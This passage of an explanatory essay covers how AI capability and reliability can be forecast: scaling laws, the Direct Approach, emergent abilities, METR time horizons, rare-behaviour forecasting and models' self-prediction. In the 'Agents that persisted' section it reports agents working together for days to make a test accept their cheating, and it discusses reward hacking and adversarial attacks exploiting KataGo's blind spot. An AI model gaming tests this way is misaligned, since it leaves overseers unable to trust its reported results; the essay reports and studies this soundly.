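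*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates three ways an agent can fail. The agent may have read a crucial fact and lost it among thousands of later tokens, it may never have looked for the fact, or it may have had the fact and acted badly anyway. Its values need fixing only in the last case. The post predicts that lost information causes most of the inconsistency. It proposes testing this by repeating the crucial fact just before the decision to see if the failure goes away, but reports no results. If the prediction is right, most of the inconsistency comes from limited memory, not from a wrong goal or a general lack of purpose.

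In what seems the fairest reading of the study, a commenter defending it on RobertM's post argued that if AI systems became good at pursuing goals before they acquired the right ones, their failures should be consistent, so inconsistent failures count against that hypothesis. But the commenter also called the study "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

### Agents that persisted

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents worked together for days to make a test accept their cheating. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, carried out the investigation. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

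Failures like this are sustained and purposeful, which is hard to reconcile with the view that strong agents fail mainly by accident. But they don't contradict the measurements. Hägele and colleagues said that agents pursuing badly chosen training goals would remain a problem, and recommended more work on reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Cheating on a test looks like an example. Their data also came from agents working alone. A group of agents that check and build on each other's work may correct many of the errors that would make a single agent fail, much as averaging does.

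Neither body of evidence shows how often agents fail in each way. Investigators hear about striking incidents, but no one counts the agents that drifted off task and achieved nothing. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst ones, which would help show whether the agents were seeking a score or something more general, such as power.

### Superhuman but beatable

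A perfect goal-seeker would also be impossible to exploit. Go, for example, has no dice or hidden information, so if the scoring prevents draws, one player can force a win from any position. A perfect player in a winning position will therefore beat any opponent, however strange the opponent's moves.

KataGo, a leading Go program, is much stronger than any human professional. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that an opponent they had trained to find its weaknesses could beat it, even though this opponent lost to human amateurs. The opponent won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the program wrongly evaluated as safe. People could also learn this strategy and beat top programs with it. Researchers have since tried defences, including training Go programs against such attacks, but newly trained opponents beat the defended programs.

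Suppose a program misjudges one position in a million. In 200-move games against ordinary opponents, it will run into such a position about once in 5,000 games, but an opponent who knows how to steer the game there can do it every time. If the program became ten times more accurate, ordinary opponents would see the mistake about once in 50,000 games, but that opponent might still win every game. Strength against ordinary opponents is an average, so it is a poor measure of the worst case.

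These losses are also repeatable, so most of the error would count as bias under Hägele and colleagues' measure. But KataGo is pursuing the intended goal of winning and loses because it has a blind spot. Consistent failure is therefore not enough to show that an agent has a goal its developers didn't intend. An agent with such a goal could also have blind spots, and people much weaker than the agent might be able to use them to stop it, which would be impossible against a perfect goal-seeker.

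## Can a model's strength be forecast before it is trained?

Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well before they train it, even from test models trained with thousands of times less computation. Forecasting its skills is much harder, because two models can have the same loss and be good at different things, and a skill people care about a lot may barely affect the loss.

### Forecasting the loss

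A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of trained models, which developers use to predict the losses of larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When each model is the best size for the computation used to train it, C, the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

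This formula has no floor, so it implies that enough computation would bring the loss close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten somewhere. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and finds that nearly every study that leaves out the floor gets an exponent of about 0.05, so that measurement has held up. But extending the formula to larger models can give wrong forecasts. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a formula without a floor to the smaller models in the Pythia family, and its forecast of the 12-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.5 nats too low.

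The 2020 study also wrongly advised developers with ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and built Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla took about as much computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. The Hoffmann formula puts Chinchilla's excess loss at 0.25 nats and Gopher's at 0.30.

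The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company predicted the model's final loss on its internal code without using any results from the run. OpenAI based the prediction on a scaling law with a minimum loss, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and it was very accurate.

Forecasts have improved since then, mostly because the formulas now account for more factors. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted curves to 221 published training runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of larger models to within about 1% on average. *InfoLaw* (2026) adds a measure of training text quality. It predicted losses for mixtures of text outside its fitting data, and for models of up to 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.15%.

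Most of a model's loss is unavoidable, so a 1% error in predicting the total is a much larger error relative to the avoidable part. On a loss of 2 nats, a 1% error is 0.02 nats, or 8% of Chinchilla's excess (avoidable) loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used models of 14 and 30 million parameters to predict models up to 20 times larger. It reports that its law carries over cleanly, but the typical error was about 8% of the total loss, or a quarter of a nat on a loss of 3.

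As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, a small mistake in the exponent also matters more the further one extends the curve. If the exponent for the excess loss is wrong by 0.01, the forecast of the excess loss will be off by about 10% for a run 10,000 times larger than the biggest test run, and by about 20% for one 100 million times larger. Any error in the floor adds to that.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that laws from small models are often unreliable mainly because developers poorly tune the settings they choose before training, such as how fast the parameters change. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4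 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes both sizes equally badly will therefore see too steep an improvement with size and expect too much of the next model.

Lourie and colleagues found that even well-tuned laws disagreed when extended far enough, because the forecast then depends almost entirely on the estimated floor. They compared two transformer designs that differ in where they put a normalisation step. The design that did worse in the experiments was forecast to eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but never if they shared one.

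### The Direct Approach

Even if we trust a forecast that a model will have 0.01 nats of excess loss, it isn't obvious what that model could do. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed an answer, which became known as the Direct Approach, in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI. They asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from real text.

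The ideal judge knows both the true probabilities and the model's. Take the shop that closes at five 80% of the time, and a model that predicts 70%. If a text reports "five", the judge multiplies the odds that the text is real by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14. If it reports "six", the judge multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. Over many real reports, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.026 per report, which is exactly the model's excess loss. The judge starts at even odds, so

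tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) / excess loss.

To reach odds of 100 to 1, whose logarithm is 4.6, the judge needs about 180 reports from shops. For a model with an excess loss of 0.25 nats per token, the judge needs about 18 tokens, and for one at 0.01 nats, about 460. These are averages, since a single odd phrase can reveal the model sooner. They also depend on the floor. If Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.16 nats rather than 0.25, as Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the judge needs 29 tokens instead of 18.

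Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge learns from each token as an ideal judge would, but more slowly, by a constant "slowdown factor". Staff at Epoch AI guessed that the factor was probably between about 10 and 290. In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Yuxi Liu (2024) got a lower figure of 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a bot, and were right 60–70% of the time. Liu's estimate is rough because the game used several models and Liu had to guess the excess loss of GPT-4, the only one with a usable estimate.

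| Excess loss (nats) | Ideal judge | Human judge, slowdown of 10 | Human judge, slowdown of 50 | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 tokens | 180 | 920 | 4 × 10²³ |
| 0.10 | 46 tokens | 460 | 2,300 | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.01 | 460 tokens | 4,600 | 23,000 | 5 × 10³² |

The last column uses Liu's version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, under which halving the excess loss takes about 90 times as much computation.

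Barnett and Besiroglu then reason that if an expert can't distinguish a model's full-length scientific papers from real ones, the model must be able to do what the real papers' authors did. For a 10,000-token paper, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁰ operations with a slowdown factor of 50. With a factor of 10, it gives about 7 × 10³⁴, because a sharper judge is harder to fool. A fivefold difference in the slowdown factor therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about 35,000.

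Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound, because a model can be highly competent without resembling a person. For example, a Go program that plays better than any professional is easy to distinguish from a human professional. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett called the method very speculative and most likely useless for its purpose. Nobody had tested it when the report came out. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) lists some of the assumptions the method needs, including that a human judge's opinion moves in the same direction as an ideal judge's at every step, only more slowly.

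The approach also ignores what kind of error lets the judge identify the model. A model might get every sum on the arithmetic worksheets right but be unable to predict which of the 30 pupils comes next. Each name multiplies the judge's odds by 30, so they reach 900 to 1 after two worksheets, even though the arithmetic is the only part a teacher would care about.

A commenter on Barnett's post asked whether the loss could keep falling without scientific ability rising, and it could. Suppose scientific papers make up 10% of the text and have an excess loss of 0.3 nats, while everything else has 0.2, for an average of 0.21. If a new model lowers the excess loss on everything else to 0.1 but doesn't improve on papers, its average falls to 0.12. The ideal judge now needs 38 tokens of the mixed text instead of 22, but still needs only 15 tokens of a scientific paper.

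The calculation also covers only base models. Post-training makes a model's text less like the internet's, so the judge would find it easier to spot, even though the model usually becomes more useful.

### Why the loss doesn't settle which skills appear

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI also forecast the model's performance on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short computer programs. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it fitted a curve to the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, then extended the curve to GPT-4. It registered the forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. They were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

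OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because it could not extrapolate from a pass rate of zero, so smaller models had to solve each problem at least occasionally. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, GPT-4 did well on a task about judging bets, although among earlier models the larger ones had done worse.

In 2022 Jason Wei and other researchers, mostly at Google, gave the name "emergent abilities" to skills that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On tests such as judging logical arguments, scores stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes, then rose quickly. If skills appear this way, a small model's failures can't be used to predict a larger one's.

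Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the tests. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin summarise the argument in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024). When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct sums instead of counting only perfect ones, the sudden improvement in GPT models' arithmetic disappeared. They also produced sudden jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

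Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right:

| Loss per token (nats) | Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.36 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

The first column improves steadily, while the last seems to leap. Someone who tracked the first column could have forecast the rest, but the last column alone would have given little warning at 3%. So Schaeffer's team was right that some jumps are predictable from a better measure. The jump still matters, because a program with one wrong token in ten may not run.

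*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on some tasks, scores begin to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold. Lourie and colleagues cite this as some of the evidence that careful scoring reduces irregular scaling but doesn't eliminate it. They also cite earlier work in which performance scaled reliably on as few as 39% of tasks.

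Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims that people often conflate. The first is that loss falls as a power law in computation, which an experiment could refute. The second is that new abilities will emerge unpredictably as loss falls. They argue that no experiment could refute the second claim because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. It therefore can't be used to forecast a particular model's failures.

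*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) starts from the same contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable skills. For multiple-choice tests, part of the explanation is that the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 1%, with the rest spread over other things it might write. A stronger model gives them 4% and 5%. Its loss on the right answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, we would need to forecast both probabilities.

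Lacking a rare skill may add only 0.0005 nats to a model's average loss. A loss forecast that is accurate to 1% can be off by 40 times that amount, so we can't use it to predict whether the model will have the skill.

The loss is much more informative when the training text stays the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that models with equal loss scored equally on later tests, whether they were trained on fresh text, repeated text or paraphrases. Lourie and colleagues cite a similar finding for models with different designs and sizes, and saw the same pattern in their own models. But they note that this relationship fails when the training data changes. A model trained on more code and less fiction than another may have the same loss but be far better at programming.

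Even when the training data is fixed, loss alone can predict a model's test score only if an earlier model with the same loss has been tested. If every model with a loss of 2.1 nats passes a certain test 60% of the time, we can predict the score of the next model to reach 2.1, but not that of the first model to reach 1.9.

### A theory with a term for strength

The quantization model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant to explain how loss can fall smoothly as models grow while individual skills appear suddenly. It assumes that models learn in separate pieces, each of which a model either has or lacks. It also assumes that models first learn the pieces that lower the average loss most, and that the size of this reduction falls off as a power of a piece's rank.

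If text requires the kth piece with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), a model that has learned the first n pieces has an excess loss roughly proportional to 1/n^a. The model learns each piece suddenly, but there are so many pieces that the total loss falls smoothly. The same assumptions therefore imply both a scaling law and emergent skills.

Suppose the number of pieces a model learns grows in proportion to its parameters, and a is 0.34, the exponent for model size in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. A model with ten times the parameters then learns ten times as many pieces. The part of its excess loss due to limited size is 46% of the smaller model's, and the rarest piece it knows comes up about 1/22 as often as the rarest piece the smaller model knows.

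Unlike most theories of ideal models, this one includes the model's strength, n. It predicts that the model will fail wherever it needs a piece beyond the nth, so it will fail at a task that needs several pieces until it has learned the rarest of them. As n grows without limit, the model approaches the perfect predictor.

Michaud's team tested this on a toy problem of many independent puzzles, some more common than others. Networks learned each puzzle fairly abruptly, with the common ones first, and the average loss followed a power law. The evidence from language models was more tentative. The team grouped tokens that seemed to draw on the same skill, and the group sizes roughly followed a power law too.

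The smooth curve by itself is weak evidence for the theory, because other theories also produce one. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu derives the loss from a model's width, depth and length of training, without any list of skills. On that account, part of the loss arises because a model stores many more features than it has room for, so they interfere with each other, and doubling the width halves that part. As such a model grew, its features would gradually interfere less.

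To forecast a particular failure with the quantization model, we would need a list, made before training, of the pieces and how often the text calls for each one. Nobody has such a list for a large model. The theory doesn't determine whether "adding" is one piece or a hundred, the same problem that Nardo's characters had. Frequency also isn't enough to predict the order in which models learn the pieces. No model will learn to find 300-digit prime factors just because pages listing them are common, and GPT-4 did best on cipher shifts other than the most common one.

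The model explains why forecasts break when developers change the data. If a company doubles the share of code in its training text, the pieces needed for programming move up the list, so a language model trained on the new mix learns different pieces from one with the same n trained on the old mix. Developers now also train on tasks with rewards on a large scale, which reorders the list again.

### Computation is a weak label

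The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its strength. Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher, although both took about the same amount to train. People often use this measure anyway, partly because outsiders can estimate it.

Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made the point much more strongly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. He wrote that algorithmic progress, or better methods rather than more computation, has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their computation have typically been too high. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company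 with more of it may well find better methods sooner.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would do as well as one of 3.6 × 10²⁷ in 2024. We can therefore infer little about a model's strength from its operation count unless we know when it was trained. A scaling law has the same limitation, because its constants change when the methods do.

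Researchers need a common scale to compare models across years. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains one, based on Ho and colleagues' work, that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that two models can be compared even if they share few tests. This is a good way to rank models, but Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no such scale has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. A gain of ten points near the bottom may not be the same amount of improvement as ten points near the top, so any claim that progress has doubled depends partly on the scale.

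Forecasting from the date alone has also become less reliable because progress has sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

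Those gains come largely from a stage of training that laws for next-token loss don't cover. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model and its post-trained version did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, so a forecast of the base model's loss covered most of what the finished model could do on such a test. Developers now get much of a model's ability from later training, so even a perfect forecast of the base model's loss would leave much of the finished model's strength unknown.

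In November 2026, METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic, after the company gave it access to internal data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities have been advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. If so, the strength of the next model depends partly on the strength of the current one, which neither a scaling law nor a straight line through past scores takes into account.

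Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's co-leader in 2020 and a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended removing the details of what drives the speed-up from the published report, saying they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Outsiders therefore lack some of the most useful evidence for forecasting the next model.

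## Can a model's reliability be forecast from tests of it or of weaker models?

You can also forecast a model's reliability without any theory, by testing the model or its predecessors and assuming that later results will follow the same pattern. The most useful pattern would be for a model to fail only on hard questions, because users could then find the difficulty at which it starts to fail and ask it only easier questions.

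### Failures on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a level in 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled words, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions and transformed text. Each task came in 15 wordings.

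The researchers used surveys of people to rate the difficulty of every question on a single scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50.

Models did worse on questions that people judged harder, so human judgements of difficulty help predict where models will fail. But models also failed on very easy questions, and stronger models hardly improved on these. The only exception was a range of easy science questions that GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest difficulty level.

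Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from avoidant ones, such as refusals and replies that don't address the question. The early GPT models avoided many questions, while GPT-4 avoided almost none. GPT-4 got more right, but it also gave wrong answers to many questions that an earlier model would have avoided. Nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models differed only in post-training, which greatly reduced avoidance and increased wrong answers. Among base models, wrong answers also became more common with size.

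People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones. They were reliable only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, which take little effort to check.

The study left out models that use tools or reason step by step, so it doesn't cover most current models. The trend away from avoidance did continue for a while. OpenAI published these results for two of its reasoning models, o1 and the later o3, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

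| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong answers as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but also gave twice as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, abstained far more often than o4-mini. How often a model abstains therefore seems to depend on how its developers train it, and extending the trend from GPT-3 to o3 would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-5-mini.

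Models still fail at some easy tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mistakes when copying long strings of 0s and 1s, which any patient person can do. In other areas, models now mostly make errors where you would expect them. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found almost perfect accuracy, with errors concentrated in questions that needed probabilistic reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge.

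Even an excellent result may not repeat. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run. Someone who tested them only once might have ranked them among the best.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of an agent's strength expresses difficulty as the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then gets six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

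odds of success = (h/t)^β,

where t is the task's length and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points give a β of about 0.81, and we can use it to work out the horizon at other levels of reliability:

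| Success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | 9 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 95% | 4 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | 30 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

The calculated rows are shaky because they depend on the curve having the right shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming METR's curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time a task takes people made almost no difference to how hard it was for AI. GPT-5's success rate on four-minute tasks may therefore be closer to 80% than to 95%. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is also much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

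METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. A model that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so passing a smaller set would be weak evidence of 99% reliability. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of setup mistakes, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

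Even a 50% horizon is easy to misread. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed third shows the kind of inconsistency Hägele and colleagues measured. The outcome is predictable for most tasks of this length, but the horizon doesn't identify which ones will fail.

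METR's tasks are almost too easy to measure the latest models. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures with which to set an upper limit. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Its 80% horizons are shorter and easier to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at 4 hours.

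*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of tasks that a computer can mark, but they can't easily do the same with tasks that need judgement, so progress on the first kind of task is a poor basis for forecasting progress on the second.

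### From the test to the workplace

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Some of his evidence comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer must be able to mark every METR task, none involves working with other agents, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin also objects that the sample of people whose times METR used was small and unrepresentative.

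Naam compared the benchmark with data from inside two AI companies. On real work, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and Epoch AI's index were 41 and 33 times as long.

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project. Someone who knows the project well could be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. That would still leave a gap of three or four times, presumably because real work is messier. A horizon measured on tidy tasks is therefore a forecast for tidy tasks only, and the gap may not stay the same size.

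Naam's comparison is based partly on OpenAI's data about its own researchers' agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for some broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

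Some of these differences may come from task length, since checking on a training run could be a shorter job than writing serving code. Even so, a manager who knew only the average would trust the agents too much with serving code and too little with monitoring.

The average can also rise when no model has improved. If researchers give their agents 40 monitoring tasks and 60 serving-code tasks, the agents will complete about 47 of the 100 at the rates above. If the researchers then learn what the agents are good at and switch to 70 monitoring tasks and 30 serving-code tasks, the agents will complete about 63. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its reported gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

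Rankings have the same problem. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Astra's horizon should then be about 1.3 times as long as Fable's, even though Fable scores higher on software engineering, which makes up much of METR's test.

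A high rank doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the organisation's standard for employees.

### Rating what each question demands

One response to uneven results is to replace the single measure of strength with a profile. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes how to do this using 18 written rubrics, most of which cover a field of knowledge or an ability, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or expressing things in words. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same ratings to choose small subsets of tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each question from 0 to 5 on each rubric, based on how much of that ability or knowledge a correct answer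 needs.

The next step is to run a model on many rated questions and see how its success falls as each demand rises. Suppose a model gets about half the questions right at level 4 of quantitative reasoning, but drops to that success rate at level 2 of spatial reasoning. It will probably manage a compound interest question that needs level 3 quantitative reasoning and no spatial reasoning, but fail a question about the volume of a folded box that needs level 2 quantitative and level 4 spatial reasoning. People might find the two questions equally hard, so a single scale of difficulty wouldn't separate them.

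Finally, the researchers build an "assessor", a second model that takes a question's ratings and predicts whether the first model will answer it correctly. An additional rating covers how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can pass a multiple-choice question by guessing. The researchers report that assessors have high predictive power on questions they haven't seen, including questions from new tasks and benchmarks. To judge this claim, you have to know the first model's overall success rate. If it gets 85% of questions right, someone who always predicts success will be correct 85% of the time and will never identify a failure.

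The ratings describe questions rather than models, so researchers can reuse them for every new model. But each model needs its own profile, which requires running it on enough rated questions.

The abilities were also chosen to be meaningful to people, so the profile may miss failures that have no human counterpart. GPT-4, for instance, decoded ciphers far better when the answer was an ordinary sentence than when it was a jumble of unlikely words. For a person, shifting the letters back is the same task in both cases, and a rubric for logical reasoning would presumably rate them about the same. To predict the difference, an assessor would need a rating for how probable the answer is as text, the quantity McCoy and colleagues took from theory.

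### Behaviours too rare to see in a test

A company might test a model on 1,000 requests before release and then receive a million a day. If one request in 100,000 would make the model give dangerous instructions, the test would probably miss the problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast such failures.

Researchers can measure the probability that a model would produce a behaviour in response to each test request, without waiting for the behaviour to happen. If the behaviour is one particular output, this probability is the product of the model's probabilities for each token, so it can be measured even when it is one in a billion. They then examine how the highest probabilities rise as the number of requests grows.

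For many distributions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three known shapes, and the method assumes the one called the Gumbel distribution. If p is the highest probability you would expect among n requests, this gives

−ln p = C × n^(−k).

The researchers plot the ten highest results on suitable logarithmic scales, fit a straight line to them to estimate C and k, and extend the line to the number of requests they expect after release.

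A rough example needs only two of the ten. Suppose the highest probability among 1,000 test requests is one in a million, and the tenth highest is one in 100 million. The tenth highest is about the maximum you would expect from 100 requests, so −ln p falls by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If it keeps falling at that rate, −ln p is 5.8 at a million requests. The worst request would then have about a 0.3% chance of producing the behaviour, although no request in the test had more than a 0.0001% chance.

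The forecast is sensitive to the slope:

| Tenth-highest probability in the test | Forecast for the worst of a million requests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 32 million | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 340 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 60 |

The highest probability in the test is one in a million in every row, so a lower tenth-highest value means a steeper climb and a worse forecast. Using ten points instead of two should make the slope more stable, but the forecast still uses only ten points out of 1,000 to predict something a thousand times rarer. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

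The method also needs the test requests to resemble the ones users will send. It can't cover an attacker who searches for the worst request, as in the attacks on KataGo.

### Asking the model

Forecasting would take much less work if models could predict their own failures. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (ICLR 2026). They asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and asked again as the models worked through multi-step tasks.

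Every model was overconfident, but most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance of success on tasks it completes 60% of the time, and 70% on tasks it completes 20% of the time. Both estimates are far too high, but they rank the tasks correctly. Anyone who has measured the model's success rates can correct for the overconfidence by reading 90% as 60%. A model that predicts 40% for every task, and succeeds 40% of the time, is not overconfident, but its predictions don't help you choose between tasks.

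Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, although Claude models did improve. On the multi-step tasks, models that reason before answering did about as well as other models or worse. Several of the strongest models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task, so an agent's progress report halfway through may be less trustworthy than its first estimate.

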